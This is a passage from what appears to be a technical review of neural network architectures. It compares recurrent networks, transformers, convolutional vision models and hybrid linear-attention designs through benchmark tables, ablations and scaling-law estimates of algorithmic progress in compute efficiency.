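| GNMT | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
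| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| MoE | Recurrent, mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | Recurrent | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | Convolutional | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Smaller transformer | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

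Both transformers trained on a single machine with eight P100 GPUs, the smaller for 12 hours and the larger for 3.5 days. For the other systems, the paper gives only total compute, not hardware or training time.

On English–German, the smaller transformer beat the best earlier single model, MoE, with about a sixth of the compute. On English–French, the smaller transformer did worse than every earlier system in the table, but the larger one beat MoE with about a fifth of the compute. The paper's running text gives the larger transformer's English–French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, but both figures are higher than any earlier single model's score. The ConvS2S ensembles used 23 times as much compute as the smaller transformer on English–German and 52 times as much as the larger one on English–French. But ensembling is an inefficient way to raise BLEU, since the ConvS2S ensembles took eight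 times the compute of a single ConvS2S model and gained only about one point.

The ratios of 5 and 6 are rough. The transformers scored higher than MoE, so MoE would have needed even more compute to match them, which would make the true ratios larger. On the other hand, the FLOP figures are really GPU time multiplied by an assumed speed. The smaller transformer had 65 million parameters and processed about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens in each of 100,000 steps. A source token and a target token together pass through the whole model about once, so the 6ND rule gives

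6 × 65 million × 2.5 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less than a third of the listed figure. If recurrent systems used their GPUs even less efficiently, the table overstates their operations by more. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the transformer performed about 1.85 times as many operations per second on each GPU as a recurrent model. If the same factor applied here, a sixfold difference in GPU time would be only about a threefold difference in operations.

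The BLEU scores are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues found that cleaning up punctuation and word boundaries after translation could add about 0.6 points, nearly half of the smaller transformer's lead over the mixture-of-experts model (MoE) on English–German.

### Heads, size and dropout

Vaswani and colleagues also changed one part of the smaller model at a time and measured how each change affected translation on a separate set of English–German sentences.

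| Version | Parameters | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 heads, 6 layers, dropout rate 0.1) | 65 million | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 65 million | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 16 heads | 65 million | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 65 million | 5.01 | 25.4 |
| 2 layers | 36 million | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| Vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 512 | 168 million | 4.66 | 26.0 |
| No dropout | 65 million | 5.77 | 24.6 |
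| Dropout rate 0.2 | 65 million | 4.95 | 25.5 |

At equal compute, a model with one attention head scored 0.9 BLEU points lower than a model with eight, but a model with 32 heads also scored lower than the one with eight. Making the model two and a half times larger raised the score by only 0.2 points, although perplexity fell clearly.

Removing dropout lowered the BLEU score by 1.2 points and raised the loss by ln(5.77/4.92) ≈ 0.16. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by less and raised the loss about half as much. If sentences average 25 to 30 tokens, the model was trained on each sentence about 20 times, so overfitting was a risk. For English–French, which had eight times as many sentence pairs, Vaswani and colleagues reduced the larger model's dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.1.

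The first transformer therefore depended on dropout. If the 1.2-point drop carried over to the test sentences, the smaller transformer would have scored about 26.1 without dropout, roughly equal to MoE's 26.03, while still using much less compute. But a shorter training run or another way of limiting overfitting might have recovered part of that drop.

None of these ablations replaced self-attention with recurrence, so they do not show how much the central change contributed.

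### Recurrent networks with the transformer's techniques

The recurrent systems already let the decoder attend to the source sentence. The transformer added self-attention and several smaller changes.

*How Much Attention Do You Need?* (Domhan, 2018) separated the effects of these changes by turning a recurrent network into a transformer step by step, leaving out only self-attention. The table shows average BLEU over three runs on a newer English–German dataset of 5.9 million sentence pairs.

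| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 23.8 |
| + multiple attention heads | 24.4 |
| + position vectors | 24.1 |
| + layer normalization | 24.0 |
| + attention to the source after every decoder layer | 25.5 |
| + feed-forward layers | 26.7 |
| Transformer | 27.6 |

The last recurrent version closed about three-quarters of the gap without any self-attention. That share falls to just over half when measured from a better recurrent baseline, which fed its previous output back in as input and scored 25.5. The feed-forward layers also made the network larger, so part of their benefit may come from size.

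Chen and colleagues closed the whole gap. Besides multiple heads and layer normalization, they gave GNMT a better encoder and newer training methods. These included label smoothing, which trains a model to assign a little probability to words other than the correct one, and synchronous training, in which all GPUs combine their gradients before each update.

| Model | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French |
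|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 |
| Larger transformer, retrained | 27.94 | 40.73 |
| Improved recurrent model | 28.49 | 41.00 |

On English–French, removing label smoothing lowered the recurrent model's score by 0.7 points, and removing synchronous training lowered it by 1.3. Much of the progress since GNMT therefore came from techniques that worked in both recurrent models and transformers. The transformer still needed less GPU time.

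Chen and colleagues may not have tuned the two models equally, because the improved recurrent model was their own proposal. They also compared the two designs at only one size, about 375 million parameters. A tie at that size does not rule out a large difference in either direction at a hundred times the compute.

The two experiments gave different results for layer normalization. It slightly lowered BLEU in Domhan's network, but both of Chen and colleagues' models failed to train without it. A component's measured contribution depends on the rest of the system, so adding up the effects measured in separate ablations can give the wrong total.

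They agree, however, that self-attention is most useful in the encoder. Chen and colleagues scored 41.12 with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder, but only 39.92 with the reverse. Domhan could replace self-attention in the decoder with little or no loss in most tests. This result is specific to translation, where the encoder reads the whole source sentence, and may not apply to language models that have only a decoder.

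The transformer's advantage also depended on the amount of training data. Tang and colleagues trained a transformer and a standard recurrent network with the same software and mostly the same settings. With 5.9 million sentence pairs, the transformer scored 26.7 and the recurrent network 23.3. With about 135,000 pairs, the two performed similarly.

### Changes to the transformer itself

After 2017, researchers published many supposed improvements to the transformer, but developers adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues retested more than 40 of these modifications in one codebase. They pretrained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it on several tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They also trained each version separately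 on English–German translation.

| Version | Parameters | Operations, relative to standard | Loss | SuperGLUE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 27.0 |
| RMS normalization | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.821 | 75.5 | 27.1 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.1 billion | 1.1 | 1.758 | 75.4 | 26.8 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 3.6 | 2.053 | 70.1 | 23.9 |
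| Lightweight convolution | 224 million | 0.9 | 1.989 | 63.1 | 24.7 |
| Random Synthesizer | 254 million | 0.9 | 2.009 | 54.3 | 26.4 |

Most changes to the transformer did not help. Those that did were mainly small, like SwiGLU, which lets one part of the feed-forward layer scale another, and RMS normalization, a simpler form of layer normalization. Other helpful changes added parameters or computation, like the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. Several of the helpful changes had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that reported gains partly depend on software details.

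Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which could favor the standard design. To check this, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. The best configuration reduced the model's early-training loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard transformer's loss at the same point was 2.182. Six of the 12 inventors they contacted replied, and all six confirmed that the new implementations were correct. This makes coding errors a less likely explanation for the results, but the experiment covered only one model size.

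The last two rows of the table concern self-attention. The Random Synthesizer replaces it with weights that depend on a word's position but not on the words themselves. It translated almost as well as the standard transformer but scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE. Sentence translation, the task used in the early comparisons with recurrent networks, may therefore be a poor test of what self-attention adds to a pretrained language model.

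Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMS normalization, which were standard by then. They estimated that 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive, so they applied a stricter threshold. Only two changes passed it, improving average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 0.9 and 0.7 points. The change with the 0.7-point gain failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

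Results were also more favorable with larger models. Seven promising changes that trained successfully at 3 billion parameters all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky baseline run would make every change look better than it was.

Their results also show that designs with similar loss can differ widely in benchmark accuracy. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, which sets each weight independently, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

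### Transformers for images

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) applied the transformer to images with few changes. Its model, the Vision Transformer, cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. The Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from data.

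The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on three datasets and fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Images | Dropout rate in pretraining | Base model (86 million parameters) | Large model (307 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.1 | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 0.1 | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 0 | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on the smallest dataset, the larger Vision Transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than ResNets, a type of convolutional network. When trained on the largest dataset, the larger Vision Transformer did clearly better than the smaller one, and the Vision Transformers overtook the ResNets. Dropout helped only on the two smaller datasets, which is consistent with the results on text.

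Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated that Vision Transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets on JFT-300M to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five tasks. Their experiment covered many model sizes, which gives some indication of whether the gain changes with scale. At about 80.7% on ImageNet, a Vision Transformer used 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP and a ResNet used 9.6 × 10^19, a ratio of 1.7. At about 87.2%, they used 1.6 × 10^21 and 3.3 × 10^21, a ratio of 2.1. The gain hardly grew while compute increased about thirtyfold, although two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend.

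The ResNet design dated from 2015, however, and convolutional networks had improved since. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that researchers had already tried separately, producing a purely convolutional network that competed with leading vision transformers. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, pretraining convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion images. Their largest network reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They estimated that a Vision Transformer with 90.2% accuracy would have needed 120,000 core-hours.

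The twofold advantage disappeared against a stronger convolutional network. This comparison was not fully controlled either. Smith and colleagues used published results for the Vision Transformers, which had trained on a different version of the image collection. They also measured compute in chip time rather than operations, and NFNets were optimized for the TPU-v4 and ran less well on other chips. They concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed vision model, though transformers may still be more practical when one system has to handle both images and text.

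## Transformers and recurrent networks compared across compute budgets

Most early comparisons tested each design at a single size, so they could not show whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The advantage grows if transformers have a larger scaling exponent than LSTMs. Experiments on text suggest that the advantage over a plain LSTM does grow, but these experiments used very small models. At much larger budgets, some newer recurrent networks predict text at least as well as transformers.

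### Early measurements of scaling exponents

The earliest results, which did not include transformers, suggested that a network's design hardly affects the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which work quite differently. In *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016), Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues had lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank by 25 points by updating the state ten times per word instead of once, with the same number of parameters. Yet when the two designs trained on up to 40% of a billion-word collection, their losses fell with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066. Two speech recognizers, one with attention and one without, also shared an exponent, but both read the audio with LSTM layers.

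In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs, and compared a full transformer with a model that had a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. When data was the limiting factor, the same exponent fitted both, and the loss fell roughly as D^(−1/4), where D is the number of sentence pairs. Because the exponents are equal, the weaker design needs a fixed multiple of the data to match the stronger one. For example, if its loss is 5% higher on the same data, it needs 1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22 times as much.

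However, the mixed model kept self-attention in the encoder, where Domhan, like Chen and colleagues, had found it most useful. Bansal and colleagues also caution that their result may not hold for very different architectures.

Equal data exponents do not guarantee equal compute exponents either. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with exponents of 0.34 on parameters and 0.28 on tokens, the compute exponent is

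0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Suppose another design had the same data exponent but gained less from added parameters, with a parameter exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.34. Its compute exponent would be 0.106, and it would fall further behind as compute budgets grew, but this would not show up in experiments that vary only the data.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured compute exponents directly. At Amazon, they trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next fraction of a second of sound. Both designs had the same estimated irreducible loss, but the reducible part fell with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving it took 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. LSTMs did better at the smallest sizes, so a test there would have favored the design that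 scaled worse. From these exponents, the transformer's gain grows by a factor of

10^(1 − 0.167/0.197) ≈ 1.4

for every tenfold increase in compute. Droppo and Elibol describe one learning-rate schedule for both designs, so unequal tuning may explain part of the difference.

The 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues suggest why the gap might widen on text. LSTMs fell behind only on later tokens, and larger transformers improved more over the course of a passage than smaller ones did. If larger models benefit more from long context, a design that uses context poorly falls further behind as models grow.

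Rankings of other designs can also change with size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including the standard transformer and several variants, and found that the best design could differ from one scale to another.

### Fitting scaling laws to LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison on text. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a collection of web pages. All the models read sequences of 128 tokens, and none used dropout. Each trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the optimal number, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. The curve for each design shows the lowest loss that any of its models reached at each compute budget.

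The researchers tuned the learning rate most. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short runs, then fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from Melis and colleagues (2017). The LSTM had one layer because a two-layer version did worse at every size.

They also trained two kinds of transformer. The modern one had SwiGLU, rotary position encodings, RMS normalization before each sublayer and a newer learning-rate schedule. The 2017-style one reversed those four changes. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from each curve, then fitted a power law from 10^16 FLOP upward.

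| Design | Reducible loss | Reduction from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) | 14% |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) | 19% |

Most of the rise in the exponent, 0.022 out of 0.026, came with the 2017-style transformer. The later refinements added little to it.

Putting the constants for the LSTM and the modern transformer into the general formula for the gain function gives

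f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28/4,200

where C is the LSTM's compute.

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The same calculation for the 2017-style transformer gives C^0.247/1,250.

| LSTM budget (FLOP) | Gain, 2017-style transformer | Gain, modern transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 7 | Within the experiments |
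| 10^17 | 13 | 14 | About the largest LSTM run |
| 10^19 | 40 | 49 | Extrapolated |
| 10^22 | 220 | 340 | Extrapolated |

Gundlach and colleagues report that at a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM according to the fitted curves, or 5.9 times according to individual training runs. At a loss of 4.4, it was 29 times as efficient. The formula gives slightly lower values, about 7 and 25, probably because the published constants are rounded. Rounding the LSTM's exponent to three decimal places can alone shift the result by up to about 30%.

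The gap of 7.9 is within the range of the experiments, but the gap of 29 seems to be outside it. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, and the fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77 by extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017. The formula reaches that value at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly twice the listed compute of Vaswani and colleagues' larger transformer. An earlier version of the work put the three gaps at about 6, 28 and 91, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from the research organization Forethought. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a statistical analysis of published models, had put the gain at about 60.

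### How far to trust the extrapolation

The fits use only runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, and the largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP for LSTMs and 2 × 10^17 FLOP for transformers. A line fitted over roughly one order of magnitude therefore has to hold for another five to support a 340-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP.

The statistical error of the fits is small, at most 0.001 for each exponent, but it measures only how well the lines match the points, not whether they stay straight beyond them. If the gain at 10^17 FLOP is correct but the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller than estimated, the gain at 10^22 would be about 150. If the difference is 25% larger, the gain would be about 760. If the curves became parallel just beyond the experiments, the gain would stay at 14.

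Gundlach and colleagues support the transformer's exponent with a larger, independent study of transformers that used the same tokenizer and found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. They found very little research on how LSTMs scale and accept that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent.

Part of the difference in exponents may come from how the models grew rather than from recurrence. The transformers became both wider and deeper, while the LSTMs only became wider. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 384 numbers per token, the largest LSTM had 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters in its token vectors and only about 1.2 million in the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 13 million of its 29 million parameters in token vectors and the rest in 16 layers.

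A theory of scaling points the same way. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents and that architecture changes only the constants. They write the loss as

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where D is the number of training tokens, m the width, ℓ the number of layers and L₀ the irreducible loss. In their account, the exponent of 1/3 arises because the softmax makes learning slow down as predictions become confident. The width term comes from interference, because a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. The depth term falls because many layers average out one another's errors.

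If LSTMs followed the same formula, a one-layer LSTM could never reduce the last term, and its loss curve would look too flat. This remains a hypothesis, because Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of transformers, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. The formula predicts a compute exponent of 1/6 for large, well-trained models, well above the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for small ones. Their two-layer LSTM also counts against the hypothesis, because the second layer made the loss worse. That may be because plain LSTM layers lack the residual connections that make deep transformers trainable.

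The speech experiment avoided some of these problems. Droppo and Elibol gave their LSTMs layer normalization and residual connections, and added layers as the networks grew. The LSTM's exponent was still lower than the transformer's, but by only 15%, compared with 28% in the text experiment. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but better-built LSTMs may well fall behind more slowly.

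The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues handicapped the LSTM by stopping its backpropagation after 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections across all 128. But sequences of 128 tokens also leave out the later positions where LSTMs do worst, so longer sequences might have widened the gap.

The gain of 77 also reflects more than self-attention. Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete transformer with a plain LSTM, so their estimate covers every difference between the two designs, including parts that a recurrent network can also use. The recurrent translation model with which Chen and colleagues matched the transformer had layer normalization, many layers and attention to the source sentence, all of which the plain LSTM lacked.

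### Recurrent networks that resemble attention

Researchers have since built recurrent networks that keep most of the transformer and replace only its attention layers. Many of them start from linear attention. It replaces the exponential of the dot product between a query q and a key k with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is some function applied to each vector separately. Leaving aside the division that makes the weights add up to 1, the output at position i is then

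Σ_j v_j (φ(k_j) · φ(q_i)) = (Σ_j v_j φ(k_j)ᵀ) φ(q_i)

where j runs over the positions up to i. The sum in parentheses on the right does not depend on the query. The network can store it as one matrix and add a single term for each new token, so the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows formally that such a layer is a recurrent network. With vectors of length d, the state of each head has d² + d numbers, or 16,512 for d = 128, however long the text is.

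A matrix that only accumulates terms eventually fills up with old information. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, can also erase. In the notation of Merrill and colleagues, it updates its memory matrix S with

S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k_t has length 1, and α_t and β_t are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. Lowering α_t fades the whole memory, much like an LSTM's forget gate. The term in parentheses removes what the memory holds under the current key. With both values at 1, looking up k_t after the update returns exactly v_t. Plain linear attention would return the old and new values added together.

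Merrill and colleagues replaced β_t with 2β_t in their model, which lets an update reverse the sign of stored content as well as erase it. With this change, the layer can solve state-tracking problems that a transformer cannot.

### xLSTM and the transformer at larger budgets

The LSTM has a modern successor, xLSTM, which can process a training text in parallel and alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Their compute budgets ran from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far above those of Gundlach and colleagues. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute across almost the whole range. A plain LSTM would trail the transformer by a factor of about 34 at the smallest of these budgets and 620 at the largest,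 according to the formula C^0.28/4,200.

xLSTM gained this advantage mainly by spending less on each token. When both designs had the best size for their budget, models with equal numbers of parameters had about the same loss. But xLSTM's recurrent layers needed fewer operations than attention, so the same budget paid for a larger model.

The training texts were 8,192 tokens long, so attention required a lot of computation. If a transformer block takes 12nd² + 2n²d multiplications for text length n and width d, the n² term accounts for more than half of them at a width of 1,024 and a quarter at 4,096. Skipping the masked positions would lower both shares. Because the share falls with width, xLSTM's saving should shrink as models become wider, unless texts become longer too. Beck and colleagues also tried lengths of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As the texts grew longer, the best transformer for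 a given compute budget became much smaller, while the size of the best xLSTM changed little.

The comparison may somewhat favor xLSTM. Both designs used a training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, and the transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several members work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. But a modest bias could not hide a gap of several hundredfold. These results and the 7-billion-parameter LSTM that Danieli and colleagues trained in parallel make it unlikely that recurrence itself caused the plain LSTM's poor scaling.

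Beck and colleagues measured only loss, however, and a model with a low average loss can still have poor recall. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) tested how well one-layer models of Mamba, another recurrent design, could store pairs of items and look them up. Accuracy depended mainly on the layer's width and the size of its state, which serves as its memory, and increasing one could make up for reducing the other. The pattern held with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

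### Hybrids and current open-weight models

*Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention alone matched ordinary attention on most tasks but did worse at retrieval, while hybrids of the two did at least as well as ordinary attention, even at retrieval. In the fitted scaling curves, hybrids had a lower loss than pure transformers at every compute budget. Hybrids with ordinary attention in only one layer out of eight did well at high budgets. The developers used that ratio in Ring-flash-linear-2.0 and one layer out of five in the smaller Ring-mini-linear-2.0.

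The hybrid that Merrill and colleagues trained had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 measured by loss and about 2.0 measured by accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. It needed 49% fewer tokens than the transformer to reach the same MMLU accuracy.

| Test | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Math, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Math, after further training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
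| Code, after further training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Long texts (64,000 tokens), same extension method | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The last row comes from RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. With a different method of adapting to long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0. Its recurrent layers replaced sliding-window attention, not full attention. Three-quarters of the transformer's layers used sliding-window attention, which looks back only 4,096 tokens and takes less compute than attention to the whole text. The experiment shows that recurrent layers can improve on sliding-window attention, but it provides less evidence about replacing full attention.

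In smaller controlled experiments by the same team, the scaling exponents of hybrids and transformers were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrid's gain over the transformer would therefore stay roughly constant as compute grows, while the transformer's gain over the plain LSTM increases.

Several developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have adopted hybrids. Merrill and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, and report that the largest hybrid training runs used 36 trillion tokens. The Qwen and Kimi models use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative in most of their layers. All the listed models keep some full attention layers. When Merrill and colleagues wrote in April 2026, developers still disagreed about whether the benefits of hybrids justified the cost and risk of leaving the standard transformer.

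## Adding up individual innovations in controlled experiments

Many separate changes contribute to the compute gap between a plain LSTM and a modern transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the progress made between 2012 and 2023 by measuring these changes one at a time. Most had little effect on their own, and multiplying their separate gains overstated their combined effect.

### Single changes

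The researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They tuned the learning rate for each version and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter. They measured each gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sublayer instead of after it | 1.87 |
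| AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sine-and-cosine position encodings | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, a simpler nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| RMS normalization instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

Two other innovations were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models at no more than a factor of 2. A poor tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can raise training costs by 68%. They left tokenizers out of their total, however, because losses measured with different tokenizers are not comparable.

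### Why the gains do not multiply

If two changes work independently and give gains of 2x and 3x, using both should give a gain of 6x. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the complete modern transformer with the LSTM and with their 2017-style transformer, which reverses four of the changes at once.

| Comparison | Separate gains multiplied | Gain measured together |
|---|---|---|
| 2017-style transformer to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
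| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |

Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so the overestimate in the second row comes almost entirely from the four changes made after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one component from a modern transformer can similarly exaggerate that component's value.

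However, the size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs. The researchers measured each single change by comparing individual runs, and that method gives a combined gain of 2.7, not far below the predicted 3.55.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

One of the largest improvements after 2017 was a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and the amount of training text, rather than a new component.

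In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. Developers often call the first rule Kaplan scaling and the second Chinchilla scaling.

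Several details of the 2020 experiments made large models look better than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues point to the learning rate, which followed the same 130-billion-token schedule in every run. The loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run scheduled to end at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to the original result by copying the batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the final layer out of the parameter count. The schedule included a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should finish training before the warm-up ends.

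*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) emphasizes how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the token and position vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. These vectors make up a large share of a small model's parameters, and that share shrinks as models grow. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

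Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction instead of measuring it. They put both ways of dividing the budget into the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formulas give:

| | Kaplan scaling | Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Loss added by finite size | 0.094 | 0.195 |
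| Loss added by finite training | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Total reducible loss | 0.526 | 0.431 |

The second column has about 64 tokens per parameter, not the usual 20, because this particular fit favors smaller models than Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154), so the gain is

(0.526/0.431)^6.51 ≈ 3.7

The gain depends on scale, but it doesn't follow a simple power law. The same formulas give a gain of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules nearly match, and about 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

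This calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan scaling exactly, but the developers of the largest models did not. At Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan scaling gives about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, and correcting that allocation would give a gain of about 13 times. DeepMind trained Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. By the loss formula, an optimal model could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute, a gain of 4 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also estimates a gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of the time.

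### The total for 2023

To estimate the progress made by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues combined their experiments with the calculated and published gains. They used a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, taken from a trend through notable AI models. The total came to 3,360, which breaks down approximately as follows:

| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer with Kaplan scaling | 340 | Extrapolated from small models |
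| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | Calculated from a loss formula |
| Four changes to the transformer after 2017 | 1.33 | Measured in small models |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | Other research |

The first two gains grow with compute and together make up a factor of about 1,260. Because gains multiply, their logarithms add, and these two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithm of the total 3,360-fold gain.

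A factor of 1,260 is much larger than the 220 that the fitted curves give for a 2017-style transformer when the LSTM is trained with 10^22 FLOP. This is mainly because the total is calculated for a fixed transformer compute budget instead of a fixed LSTM budget, which gives a larger figure when the gain grows with compute.

The total depends heavily on the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's scaling exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without holding any measured result fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but most of that range is unrealistic because the altered curves no longer fit the results for small models.

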